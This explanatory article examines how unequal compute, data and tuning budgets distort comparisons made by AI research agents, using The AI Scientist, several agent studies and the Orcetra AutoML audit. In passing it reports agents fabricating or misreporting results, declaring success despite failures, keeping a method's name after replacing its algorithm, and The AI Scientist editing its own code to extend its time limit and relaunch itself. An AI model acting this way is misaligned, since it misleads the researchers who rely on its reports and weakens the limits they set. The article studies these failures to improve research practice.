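# Unequal compute, data and tuning budgets in machine learning experiments run by AI agents

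## How a correct log can support a false conclusion

A research agent is a system built on a large language model that proposes, codes, runs and reports machine learning experiments with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition, which includes any language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action in that stage. These systems often report that a new training method, model design or prompt scored higher than an existing one. Every number in such a comparison can be accurate while the explanation for the higher score is wrong, because the winning method may also have had more training, more data, more tuning or more computing time during testing.

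### Arms, budgets and confounds

Each side of a comparison is called an arm. An arm includes a method and everything it received, such as compute, data and tuning. The baseline is the arm that the proposed method has to beat. It is often a standard technique, such as AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating a language model's parameters during training.

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must fix before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so experimenters try several configurations and keep the one that worked best. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes this as the dominant strategy. A trial is one training run with one configuration. Some research agents search over whole programs instead of settings. Their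 unit is a proposal, which is one candidate program that the language model writes during the search.

An arm's budget is the set of resources it consumed:

- Training steps: how many times the training procedure updated the model's parameters.
- Data: how many examples, or tokens of text, the model learned from.
- Tuning trials: how many configurations the experimenter or agent tried before choosing one.
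- Inference compute: how much computation the finished model spent on its answers, for instance by writing longer reasoning or by drawing several answers and taking a vote.
- Attempts: how many times the agent repeated the whole procedure before reporting its best result.

Compute, data and tuning budgets overlap. For example, an arm that trains for 40% more steps at the same batch size also processes 40% more data. It also matters whether a budget figure is nominal (the limit the experimenter set) or realised (what the arm consumed according to the logs). Both figures usually come from the harness, the code that surrounds an agent and launches runs, sets limits and records results.

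More compute, data or tuning tends to raise a method's score. Extra training steps help because the model keeps learning. Extra tuning trials help partly through luck. Suppose good settings fill 1% of the search space. The chance that at least one of T random trials finds a good setting is 1 − 0.99^T, a formula Bergstra and Bengio use in a simulation of search. That chance is about 10% for 10 trials and 63% for 100. If one method gets 100 trials and the other gets 10, the first will usually look better even when both have equally good settings to find.

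Unequal budgets are a confound, meaning a difference between the arms, other than the method, that also affects the score. The usual protection is a controlled comparison, which *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes as varying one candidate while holding the rest fixed.

### The method part and the budget part

Write S(method, budget) for the score that a method reaches with a given budget, with higher values better. Suppose the new method A ran with budget a, and the baseline B ran with budget b. The log then holds two scores, and the observed gap is S(A, a) − S(B, b). Adding and subtracting S(B, a), the score the baseline would reach with the new method's budget, splits the gap in two:

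S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

The first bracket, the method part, compares two methods at one budget. The second, the budget part, compares one method at two budgets, so the new idea plays no role in it. The equation is arithmetic and holds for any scores. In practice, though, S(B, a) is the score of a run that nobody made, and it can't be calculated from the two existing runs.

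Suppose an agent trains two language models and measures their loss, an error score for which lower is better (so S is the loss with its sign reversed). It reports that the new method improved the loss by 0.08. Someone then reruns the baseline for as long as the new method ran, with its learning-rate schedule set for the new length.

| Run | Training steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 10,000 | 3.20 |
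| New method A | 14,000 | 3.12 |
| Baseline B, rerun | 14,000 | 3.13 |

The 4,000 additional steps account for 3.20 − 3.13 = 0.07 of the reported gain, or seven-eighths of it, and the method accounts for 3.13 − 3.12 = 0.01. Even that 0.01 is doubtful if a rerun with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) changes the loss by about as much.

The third run in the table is a budget-only control, which gives the baseline the same extra budget that the proposed method had. Comparing the two shows the method's advantage at 14,000 steps, which may differ from its advantage at 10,000. Running both methods at both budgets would measure each. The confound can also work against the new method. If A had run for fewer steps than B, the observed gap would probably have understated A's advantage.

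The likely size of the part of a score difference that is due to budget varies a great deal between settings. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a budget to spend on simulated experiments to find the causes of an outcome. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly right answers from 17% to 78%, with the same model and method. For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a rank correlation of +0.55 between compute used and score over 312 runs, within fixed pairings of agent and model. This is weaker evidence that budget raises scores, because an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer and so use more compute.

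In other experiments, more compute did not go with better results. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained models with allowances of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and the hours they used had a slightly negative correlation (−0.21) with how people rated the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. However, the agents also differed in ability, which confounds the correlation. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) kept the same agent, OpenAI's Codex, and moved it to faster GPUs. An automated reviewer's average score for the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. So when the arm with more compute wins, it takes a control run to show whether the extra compute was the reason.

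Human researchers made the same error long before agents did. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list of values. They found that random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials, and that random search found better models at an equal computational budget. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) cites this work as the standard demonstration that a search method's apparent advantage depends on the compute each arm receives. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) found that most variants of generative adversarial networks, a family of models that learn to produce images, reached similar scores given enough tuning and random restarts. Developers of new optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times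 as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that tuning only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. None of the new optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

### Why checking the numbers does not catch it

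An auditor would normally recompute both losses in the invented example from the saved models and get 3.12 and 3.20. Rerunning the agent's code would give about the same values and keep the confound, because the code trains one model for 14,000 steps and the other for 10,000. More random seeds would narrow the uncertainty around the 0.08 difference, but it would still be a difference between models trained for unequal numbers of steps. None of these checks produces the missing score S(B, a).

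Ding and colleagues argue that even with a system's code, random seeds and execution traces, a reader cannot tell whether a gain came from the method or from a larger inference budget unless the systems were compared at matched budgets. Of the 24 runnable systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* describes substantial fabrication by agents on open-ended research tasks. An auditor can find a fabricated result, which is a number that no run produced, by comparing the report with the logs. That comparison does not expose an unequal budget, because in that case the report and the logs agree.

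Test-set leakage is a different fault, in which information about the test examples reaches the training or the choice of model, so the score overstates how well the model will do on new data. A fresh test set exposes leakage because the inflated score drops. A fresh test set would not change the 0.08 in the invented example, because the model trained for 14,000 steps is better than the one trained for 10,000 and will stay better on new text. Unequal compute and leakage occurred together in an automated machine learning system that Zhang and Zhao audited, and unequal compute contributed more to the winning margin.

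In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe agents that reported their results accurately but drew poor conclusions from them. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every instance, and its code reproduced every result in the agents' papers. The graders still rejected both papers, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

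In one of those runs, an agent was studying how to control a model's personality by altering its weights. After an automated reviewer scored its draft 3 out of 10, the agent trained a competing steering method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the draft's main claim. The agent ran this matched comparison only after criticism, and two papers are too few to show how often agents do so unprompted.

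Some evidence suggests that agents reason well from controlled comparisons but badly from uncontrolled ones. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, experimental data from 15 simulated systems and asked which variables directly caused an outcome. When each experiment had changed one variable and held all the others fixed, the model identified exactly the right causes in 14 systems. When the experiments had changed one variable and left the rest free to respond, it did so in only 9, although there was as much data and the measurements were just as accurate. Across all 13 models in the study, the researchers traced 94.5% of the errors to the design of the experiments and the rest to the final step of inference. Finding causes in a simulator is a different task from comparing two training methods, but the weakness is relevant because a research agent that designs an unmatched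 comparison will probably not correct for it when it writes the conclusion.

### Mechanism, package and efficiency claims

Whether an unequal budget is an error depends on what the agent claims. A mechanism claim is that the new idea itself caused the gain. A package claim is only that one whole system, including its budget, scored higher than another. An efficiency claim is that a method reaches a fixed score with less of a resource.

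| Claim | Wording for the invented example | What must be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | At 14,000 steps, A lowers the loss by 0.01 | Every part of the budget, and the test | The new idea |
| Package | A with 14,000 steps reached 3.12, and B with 10,000 reached 3.20 | The test | Anything, if the claim states it |
| Efficiency | A reaches a loss of 3.13 in fewer steps than B | The target score, the test, and every resource except the one in question | The amount of that one resource |

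Claims about why a method works are the hardest to support. Tuning two methods equally means spending the same effort on each, and their best settings may differ. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters during training) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so one shared value would handicap at least one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that comparing a new optimizer with AdamW at its default settings flatters the new one, while running the new one with AdamW's settings may be unfair to it. Even with equal budgets, the cause of an improvement may be unclear if the new method contains several changes. An ablation, which is a rerun with one component removed or replaced, measures what that component contributes.

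An efficiency claim fixes the score and compares the resources needed to reach it. Wen and colleagues, for example, count the tokens each optimizer needs to reach a given loss. The size of the saving depends on whether it is measured in tokens or computing time. They note that good implementations of the fastest optimizers add less than 10% to the computation in each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, where the saving in tokens is only 1.1-fold, an overhead close to that limit would cancel most of the saving in computing time. The invented example does not yet support any efficiency claim, because nobody has measured how many steps A needs to reach 3.13.

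Package claims, which compare whole systems, are legitimate with unequal budgets as long as they state those budgets. A company choosing between two finished systems may care only about which one scores higher and what each costs to run. Ding and colleagues point to a system that improves a model while working on a problem, whose developers reported both its results and a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Readers can then ask whether spending the same amount would produce the same result again. A package claim becomes misleading when the abstract leaves out the budgets given in the results table. In the invented example, "A with 14,000 steps beat B with 10,000" is true, but "A beats B by 0.08" attributes the effect of 4,000 extra steps to the method.

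## How automated pipelines give one method more than the other

Most research agents work in a loop. The agent proposes a change, writes the code, runs it, fixes errors, compares the score with earlier scores and starts the next round from the best version so far. Nearly all of this work goes into the new method, because improving it is the agent's task. The baseline only has to supply a reference score, which needs only one run. The new method can therefore get a larger budget than the baseline even if nobody intends it.

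### Where the inequality enters

Extra budget can enter such a loop at six points:

- Frozen baseline: The agent runs the baseline once, stores its score and compares every later version of the new method with it. After 20 versions the new method has had 20 attempts and the baseline has had one.
- One-sided debugging: When the new method scores badly, the agent looks for a bug. When the baseline scores badly, the result looks like a success, so nothing prompts a search for errors.
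- Best version carried forward: Each round starts from the best code so far. Any gain from a better learning rate or a lucky run stays with the new method.
- Extended runs: A slow method hits the time limit, and the agent raises the limit for that run alone. The baseline's score still comes from a run under the old limit.
- Copied numbers: The agent takes the baseline's score from a published paper. The published run may have had more or less tuning, data or training, and the agent's own logs contain no record of it.
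- Broken or undertrained baseline: The agent rewrites the baseline from a description and makes a mistake, or trains it too briefly. The nominal budgets may match, but a broken baseline cannot benefit from its share.

A method can win just because it gets more attempts, even if it is no better than the baseline. Suppose every attempt's score, for either method, is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the new method gets n attempts and the baseline gets m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best one, so the new method wins with probability n/(n + m). With 20 attempts against one, that is 20/21, or about 95%. Attempts in a real loop are not independent, because each version builds on an earlier one, but this probably increases the advantage.

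### The AI Scientist's four stages

The AI Scientist is a research agent that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Sakana AI developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Its developers have published its search procedure and many of its prompts, so readers can follow what happens to the baseline.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two modes for an agent that runs experiments. In the template-based mode, people supply working code for a standard experiment, and the agent carries out a plan of up to five experiments in order. Each experiment has a two-hour limit, and the agent gets up to four attempts to repair code that fails. In the template-free mode, the agent writes its own code and improves it through a tree search. Each node is one experiment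 script with its results, and each child node is a repaired or improved version of its parent. A node can run for at most one hour.

The template-free search has four stages, each with its own tree:

| Stage | What the search works on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial investigation | A first working version | A prototype runs successfully |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | New configurations, skipping those already tried | Training curves settle, and the code runs on at least two datasets |
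| 3. Research agenda | The main experiments on the idea | The computing budget runs out |
| 4. Ablation | The contribution of individual components | The computing budget runs out |

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from it. Within a stage, another model chooses which working nodes to develop further, based partly on their performance.

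Only stage 2 has nodes dedicated to hyperparameters, and the methods section describes no later step that retunes the baseline. Stage 3 then uses its whole budget for the research idea. A baseline last tuned in stage 2 can therefore be compared with a method that the agent kept improving throughout stage 3. The agent may retrain the baseline inside a stage 3 script, but the pipeline does not require it. The one-hour limit per node doesn't equalise training time either, because one node's script may train the two methods for different lengths of time.

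Some nodes rerun an experiment with different random seeds, but this does not correct for one arm having had more configurations to choose from. Lu and colleagues also found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers when the search had more nodes, which is a reason to make the search longer. Each additional node spent on the new method widens the gap unless the baseline receives one too.

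A longer version of the paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), includes the prompts. The first requires "a solid baseline based on your research idea", kept simple and without extensive tuning. "Baseline" here means the first working version of the project, which can already contain the new method, rather than the method that the new one has to beat. Under a later prompt, a model has to find the biggest issue in an experiment and plan a fix, but it must never criticise a lack of statistical rigour, since a later step will deal with that. None of the tree-search prompts requires equal numbers of trials or equal training time.

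The same version gives results from an example run that compared Attribute–Jacobian Regularization (AJR) with a baseline of standard training. AJR penalises an image classifier for reacting to a misleading feature such as colour. The agent measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and colour that the classifier handles worst. AJR was already in the code in stage 1. In stage 2 the agent varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and reported the best configuration for each method.

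| Dataset | Standard training | AJR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | 0.9436 | 0.9544 | +0.0108 |
| Colored Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3152 | 0.3107 | −0.0045 |

The baseline received some tuning in this run, which is better than none, but the number of epochs was one of the tuned settings, so the best versions of the two arms may have trained for different lengths of time. AJR might need longer training, according to the earlier stage 1 summary. The agent also widened its search partly to "address the small improvement margin", and searching until the lead is large enough favours the new method even when the search covers both arms.

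The choice of node probably mattered more than the choice of method. AJR's worst-group accuracy was 0.696, 0.949 and 0.956 in three stage 1 nodes. The range of 0.26 is about 24 times AJR's lead on the digits, although the differences between nodes may not be due to chance alone.

In stage 3 the agent developed a new variant of AJR. It also added a stronger network, weight decay, a learning-rate schedule and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. All of these can also help standard training. The stage 2 score came from a weaker setup, so a fair test of the new variant would need a baseline retrained with the same additions.

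When Sakana AI announced the first version of the system in 2024, it listed as a limitation that the system could "make unfair comparisons to baselines, leading to misleading results", but did not say how often this happened. The *Nature* paper lists a lack of methodological rigour and errors in implementing experiments among the common failures, but does not mention baselines separately.

### What happened in other tests

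Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the template-based version. They gave it a simple algorithm for recommending films, a small dataset of ratings and two starting ideas, with the aim of reducing energy use. The system added ten more ideas. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven led to papers.

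In one experiment, an agent compared two forms of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data, but failed to rerun the baseline. The baseline, standard k-fold, splits the data into k parts and trains k times, leaving out a different part each time. A variant called e-fold tries to save energy by using fewer parts. The agent intended to test e-fold with two, three, four and five parts, but mistakenly used two every time. The results made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold, by design, can save energy but cannot perform better. They could spot the error because they knew which result to rule out. In a comparison of two training methods, either one could plausibly win, so the same omission would be much harder to notice.

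In another experiment, the agent claimed to have made an algorithm more energy-efficient. It cited a lower prediction error and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use increased. The evaluation's abstract describes the result as using more computational resources, though its detailed account reports an increase only in memory. The result still does not support an efficiency claim. The agent did not discuss whether the one-second saving was more than noise, or the effect of the extra memory use.

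The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious problems that Beel and colleagues found. Their test used one dataset and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce papers with later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude Code wrote and ran them. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

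One of the failed attempts tested a new training objective for world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. Its baseline was a badly broken version of Dreamer, an established world-model method. The agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software library and accidentally fed it placeholder rewards of zero. It also trained Dreamer on recorded random actions, although the method needs to collect new experience as it learns. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agent tested the hypothesis anyway. A separate evaluation agent judged the comparison invalid. Equal training steps would not have made it valid, because part of the baseline had nothing to learn from. The new method also had a bug in one line of code, which cut the new objective off from the part of the model it was supposed to train.

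In another attempt, the time limit hurt the new method. The idea was to combine a world model with a tree search for planning, but training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler algorithm and kept the old name. Both methods then got perfect scores in a test environment too easy to separate them. If the new method had won, the paper could have attributed the result to a tree search that was no longer in the code.

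Trehan and Chopra also found that the coding agent often invented its own hyperparameters instead of using those in the plan, most noticeably when it implemented baselines. In response, they added a shared configuration file and told the agent to consult it. They observed these failures in a handful of runs and did not measure how common they were.

More recent evidence comes from the two-paper study by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method shadow evaluation. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol. One research question was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data. The agent proposed a detector that beat an existing one, D3M, on synthetic data. The agent had written its own version of D3M, even though the original code was public. The human reviewer asked why and requested a comparison between the agent's version and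 the original. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that D3M lost only because the agent's version was weaker. The agent's own final review had raised a similar concern about reimplemented baselines.

Some of these runs also used far less than their nominal budget. One of the two main Opus 4.8 runs used just over a third of its model credits, and the other used about 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same allowance and used all of it in just over two days.

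### How often it happens

There seems to be no published count of how often research agents give the two arms unequal budgets. The closest figures measure other faults.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* examined 117 papers by three agents running 2026 models. The reported numbers did not match the stored results in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The study sorts weak experiments into three types: fabricated results, experiments too small to support a conclusion, and experiments that left out parts of the plan. An agent that gave the new method ten times as many trials as the baseline could still produce a paper that fits none of these types, if it followed its plan and reported every number correctly.

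*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 461 tasks taken from 51 published papers. Each task had a reference design listing what to vary and what to hold constant, and the paper reports that agents misclassified 16.1% of design variables. Letting training length vary when it should stay constant would be one such error, but the figure covers design variables in general. The models included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones.

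The shadow evaluations do not provide a rate either. They consist of five runs on two research questions and include no count of unequal comparisons. The evidence therefore shows that agents sometimes make unfair comparisons and that at least one prominent pipeline allows them, but not how common they are. Someone could start to measure this with the code and logs that the 117-paper study released along with the papers.

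### Carelessness, selection and gaming

The same unequal budget can result from carelessness, from selection by the automated loop or from deliberate gaming. The clearest examples are of carelessness, such as the k-fold baseline that the agent never reran and Dreamer's placeholder rewards. Careless errors can hurt either arm of a comparison, and in the Dreamer experiment they hurt both.

Selection can turn such errors into a consistent bias, even without any intention to cheat. When an error lowers the new method's score, the agent repairs or drops that version, but it has less reason to look for an error that weakens the baseline, because that error makes the new method look better. The AI Scientist's design allows this kind of selection, since its search chooses which nodes to develop partly by their performance. Nobody seems to have measured how much this selection inflates the results.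 One way would be to run the same pipeline twice, once as designed and once with as many trials for the baseline as for the new method.

Agents' judgement of their own results may add to the bias. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures. They suspect this comes from training models to be agreeable, but they did not test it. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. The repeated critical reviews those agents received may partly explain the difference.

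There is much less evidence of deliberate gaming, in which an agent knowingly breaks a limit or hides an unfair comparison. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of it in their agents' logs, although 7 of 11 collaborators had expected before the study to find selective reporting. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming. The sample was also only five runs. Even if none of them involved gaming, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level (since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

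In the closest case, The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit. Sakana AI reports that when experiments took too long in one run, the system tried to edit its code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited the code to launch itself, and the script kept restarting endlessly. Sakana AI describes such edits as attempts to increase the chance of success, and does not report that the system was trying to favour one method. But extending the limit only for the new method would give that method more training time, whatever the motive. Sakana AI recommends sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment), which protects a time limit only if the limit is enforced outside the code that the agent can edit.

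## Recording and enforcing what each method used

Two arms can have the same limit and use very different amounts of it. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, allowed each automated search system up to 100 experiments per task, and the average number used ranged from 14.7 to 100. Sometimes the software also applies a different limit from the nominal one. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tests coding agents with restricted working memory. In one series of runs, the 25% and 50% settings gave agents the same amount of memory, because the software never set the limit below 6,000 tokens. The median allowance was about 71% of the task's peak use without a restriction. Comparing two arms therefore requires a record of what each one used.

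### What to record for each arm

The table shows such a record for the invented example of methods A and B, in which every run had a nominal limit of three hours on one GPU.

| Item | Baseline B | New method A | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps, reported run | 10,000 | 14,000 | Training log, checked against the saved model |
| Tokens processed, reported run | 2.6 billion | 3.7 billion | Counter in the data loader |
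| Parameters | 125 million | 125 million | Saved model |
| Hardware | 1 H100 GPU, 16 CPU cores, no other jobs | Same | Job scheduler |
| Wall-clock time, reported run | 2.0 hours | 2.9 hours | Scheduler's start and end times |
| Trials started | 1 | 12 | Harness's launch log |
| Failed runs | 0 | 3 | Scheduler's exit codes |
| Discarded runs | 0 | 8 | Launch log, compared with the agent's report |
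| GPU-hours, all runs | 2.0 | 27.6 | Scheduler |
| Agent's model calls | 14 | 310 | Model provider's usage records |
| Agent's tokens | 0.3 million | 9.4 million | Model provider's usage records |

Both arms kept to the three-hour limit, but A's reported run took 45% longer than B's, and A's runs together took about 14 times as many GPU-hours. The record also shows that A's score was the best of nine completed runs. The budget-only control gave B the same 14,000 steps but did not correct for A's extra trials, which could account for the last 0.01 of A's advantage.

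Both methods in a comparison need the same counting rules. Chen and colleagues count every token a model trains on, including repeats, so their figure can exceed the size of the dataset. They count an update that combines several small batches as one step, and they exclude startup, compilation, evaluation and the first ten updates from training time. These choices are reasonable, but an exclusion can hide a difference between methods. For example, their count of arithmetic operations leaves out the optimizer's own work, so it would be a poor measure for comparing two optimizers if one does more work per update.

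Failed runs belong in the record because they used resources and may have taught the agent something. In Auto-Research Arena, an experiment counts against the budget in a central ledger as soon as GPU work begins, even if the run later crashes or the agent abandons it. Without such a rule, an agent could start many runs, stop the unpromising ones early and report only the rest as its trials.

A log of training runs also leaves out the agent's language model calls. In the research agent *PrimeScientist* (2026), planning alone used 38% of the tokens. Calls that serve both arms, such as those for reading background papers, are better listed as shared than assigned to one arm. The record should separate new input from cached input, which providers charge less for. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that the same job cost $0.08 through one coding agent and $1.86 through another, mostly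 because of differences in caching.

Identifying a language model takes more than its name. *BAGEN* (2026) logs the exact model identifier, provider, date, endpoint, reasoning setting, output limit and temperature for each model it tests. If an agent develops the two arms of a comparison a month apart, these fields can show that it used a different model version for each.

Times and counts should come from systems that the agent can't edit, such as the scheduler and the provider's usage records. When the training script is the only source for steps and tokens, as it often is, an auditor can check its figures against the saved model and the running time.

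### The Orcetra comparison

Orcetra is a small program for automated machine learning (AutoML), the choice of a model and its settings for a table of data without human help. It tries a fixed set of standard models, then spends its remaining time on a random search that favours the kinds of model that have worked best so far. It works in a loop similar to a research agent's, though it isn't one. Its developers, Zhang and Zhao, compared it with two established AutoML systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, and later audited their own result.

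| System | Nominal limit | Median realised time | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 60 s | 120 s | 57.1% |
| AutoGluon | 60 s | 62 s | 21.6% |
| FLAML | 60 s | 70 s | 10.9% |

The remaining 10.3% were ties. Orcetra's lead over FLAML had a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so chance variation across datasets is very unlikely to explain it. But a p-value can't rule out a bias that affects every dataset in the same direction.

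Orcetra overran its 60-second limit because it checked the time only before training each candidate model and never interrupted a run. A large model that started at 59 seconds could therefore run for minutes. Orcetra exceeded the limit on 78% of datasets, took more than twice the limit on half of them, and in the worst case ran for 1,351 seconds. FLAML also overran because its limit covers the search but not the final training run.

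Machine load made the inequality worse. The computer had 20 processor cores and worked on four datasets at once, and every training run was set to use all 20. Under this load, FLAML and AutoGluon roughly kept to their time limits and so tried fewer models, while Orcetra ran for longer instead.

A later rerun of the 131 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, showed how much machine load could matter. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its own scores were identical on 117 datasets. AutoGluon's score fell on 88 datasets and FLAML's on 59. Zhang and Zhao had added a step to Orcetra that combines several models, but it never produced the winning model. Orcetra's median time rose from 97 to 146 seconds, a sign that the machine was busier. Merging this rerun with the original results would have raised Orcetra's overall win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%.

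Orcetra also had an advantage in scoring. It tested every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while FLAML and AutoGluon chose their models on training data and used the test data once.

In *AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping*, Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers (2025) tested 11 AutoML systems on 104 tasks and found that the systems' ranking stayed fairly consistent across time limits. The short time limit was therefore probably not the problem in itself.

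Zhang and Zhao then ran a corrected comparison on a random sample of 143 datasets. A separate process enforced Orcetra's deadline and could kill its search after a grace period. Each of the four parallel jobs had five cores to itself. Orcetra now chose its model using a validation set (data held back from training), retrained that model on all the training data, and scored it once on the test data.

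| Result on the same 143 datasets | Original run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra won | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon won | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML won | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Tie | 9.8% | 10.5% |

In the corrected run, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62. It beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39 and p = 0.66). AutoGluon ran without one of its usual models, so its true win rate may be higher. The August 2026 version of the paper has placeholders for three graphs because the corrected run was still in progress, so these results may change slightly.

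### How much of the drop came from compute

Orcetra's win rate fell by 25.1 percentage points. To measure the effect of choosing on the test data, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches in three ways on 104 datasets:

| How Orcetra's model was chosen | Share of data used to train it | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 64% | 37.5% |
| Best validation score | 64% | 32.7% |
| Best validation score, then retrained | 80% | 40.4% |

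The first two rows differ only in the selection rule, so the gap of 4.8 points, or five datasets out of 104, directly measures its effect. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining 20 or so points to unequal compute, but they calculated that share by subtraction and did not measure it in a separate run.

The subtraction also mixes two sets of datasets. Orcetra won 40.4% of the 104 datasets under the corrected rules but 34.3% of the 143. The 4.8 points may understate the effect of test-set selection in the original run, where a longer search could have tried more candidates.

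The corrected run also guaranteed every system a share of the processor. Orcetra's search trained on 64% of each dataset instead of 80%, because the rest of that 80% was used for validation. The last two rows of the table suggest that the amount of data matters, since retraining on 80% raised the win rate by 7.7 points, a larger effect than the selection rule had. Retraining helps the final model, but it can't correct a poor choice made earlier with less data.

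The accidental regression rerun is the best evidence for a large compute effect. Orcetra's scores barely changed, but its win rate rose 16 points, from 53.4% to 69.5%, apparently because the heavier load had slowed its competitors. An effect that large could account for much of the unexplained drop. It would also mean that both the competitors' lack of processor time and Orcetra's extra minutes mattered.

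An earlier 30-second comparison, however, suggests that extra time was not the main cause of Orcetra's lead. Zhang and Zhao ran it one dataset at a time, so the systems did not compete for cores. The median times were almost equal, at 30.0 seconds for Orcetra and 31.3 for FLAML, but Orcetra still beat FLAML on 78.4% of the datasets, compared with 76.6% in the 60-second run. Test-set selection and the datasets where Orcetra still ran long could each explain part of this result. Zhang and Zhao did not repeat the 30-second comparison under the corrected rules.

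A direct measurement would change one thing at a time. For example, four runs could test each combination of an enforced or unenforced deadline and shared or separate cores, with the same selection rule and data. Comparing them would separate the effect of Orcetra's overruns from the effect of crowding on its competitors.

Zhang and Zhao also tried an easier check, keeping only the datasets where Orcetra took no longer than its competitors. Its win rate was 49.4% on the 174 datasets where it matched FLAML's time, and 44.4% on the 63 where it matched both systems. Time seems to have mattered, but these win rates aren't estimates of a fair comparison. Orcetra usually finished on time when its models trained quickly, as they do on small or simple tables, so the filter keeps mostly easy datasets and drops the slow ones, where the result might be different. The filter also doesn't correct for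 crowding, because two systems can run for equal times while one gets less of the processor.

Dropping failed runs causes a similar bias. In *AMLB*, the standard benchmark for AutoML systems, Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) found that failures were related to dataset properties such as size. A system that crashes on hard datasets would get a higher average if those datasets were left out of its results. The benchmark instead gives a failed run the score of a model that makes the same prediction for every input.

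### How much choosing on the test data can add

The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose K candidates have the same true accuracy, and each measured accuracy has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by at most σ√(2 ln K).

The bound follows from a short argument. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(t · max ε)] ≤ K · exp(t²σ²/2)

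The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of K positive terms can't exceed their sum, and each term has an expected value of exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

For accuracy, σ = √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test examples. Orcetra's mean accuracy on classification tasks was 0.749 and the median test set had 6,000 examples, so σ is about 0.56 percentage points. The original run did not log the number of candidates, K, so Zhang and Zhao assumed 40, which makes √(2 ln K) about 2.72. The exact number makes little difference, because the factor only rises from 2.45 with 20 candidates to 2.86 with 60. The bound is typically 1.30 percentage points when calculated separately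 for each dataset.

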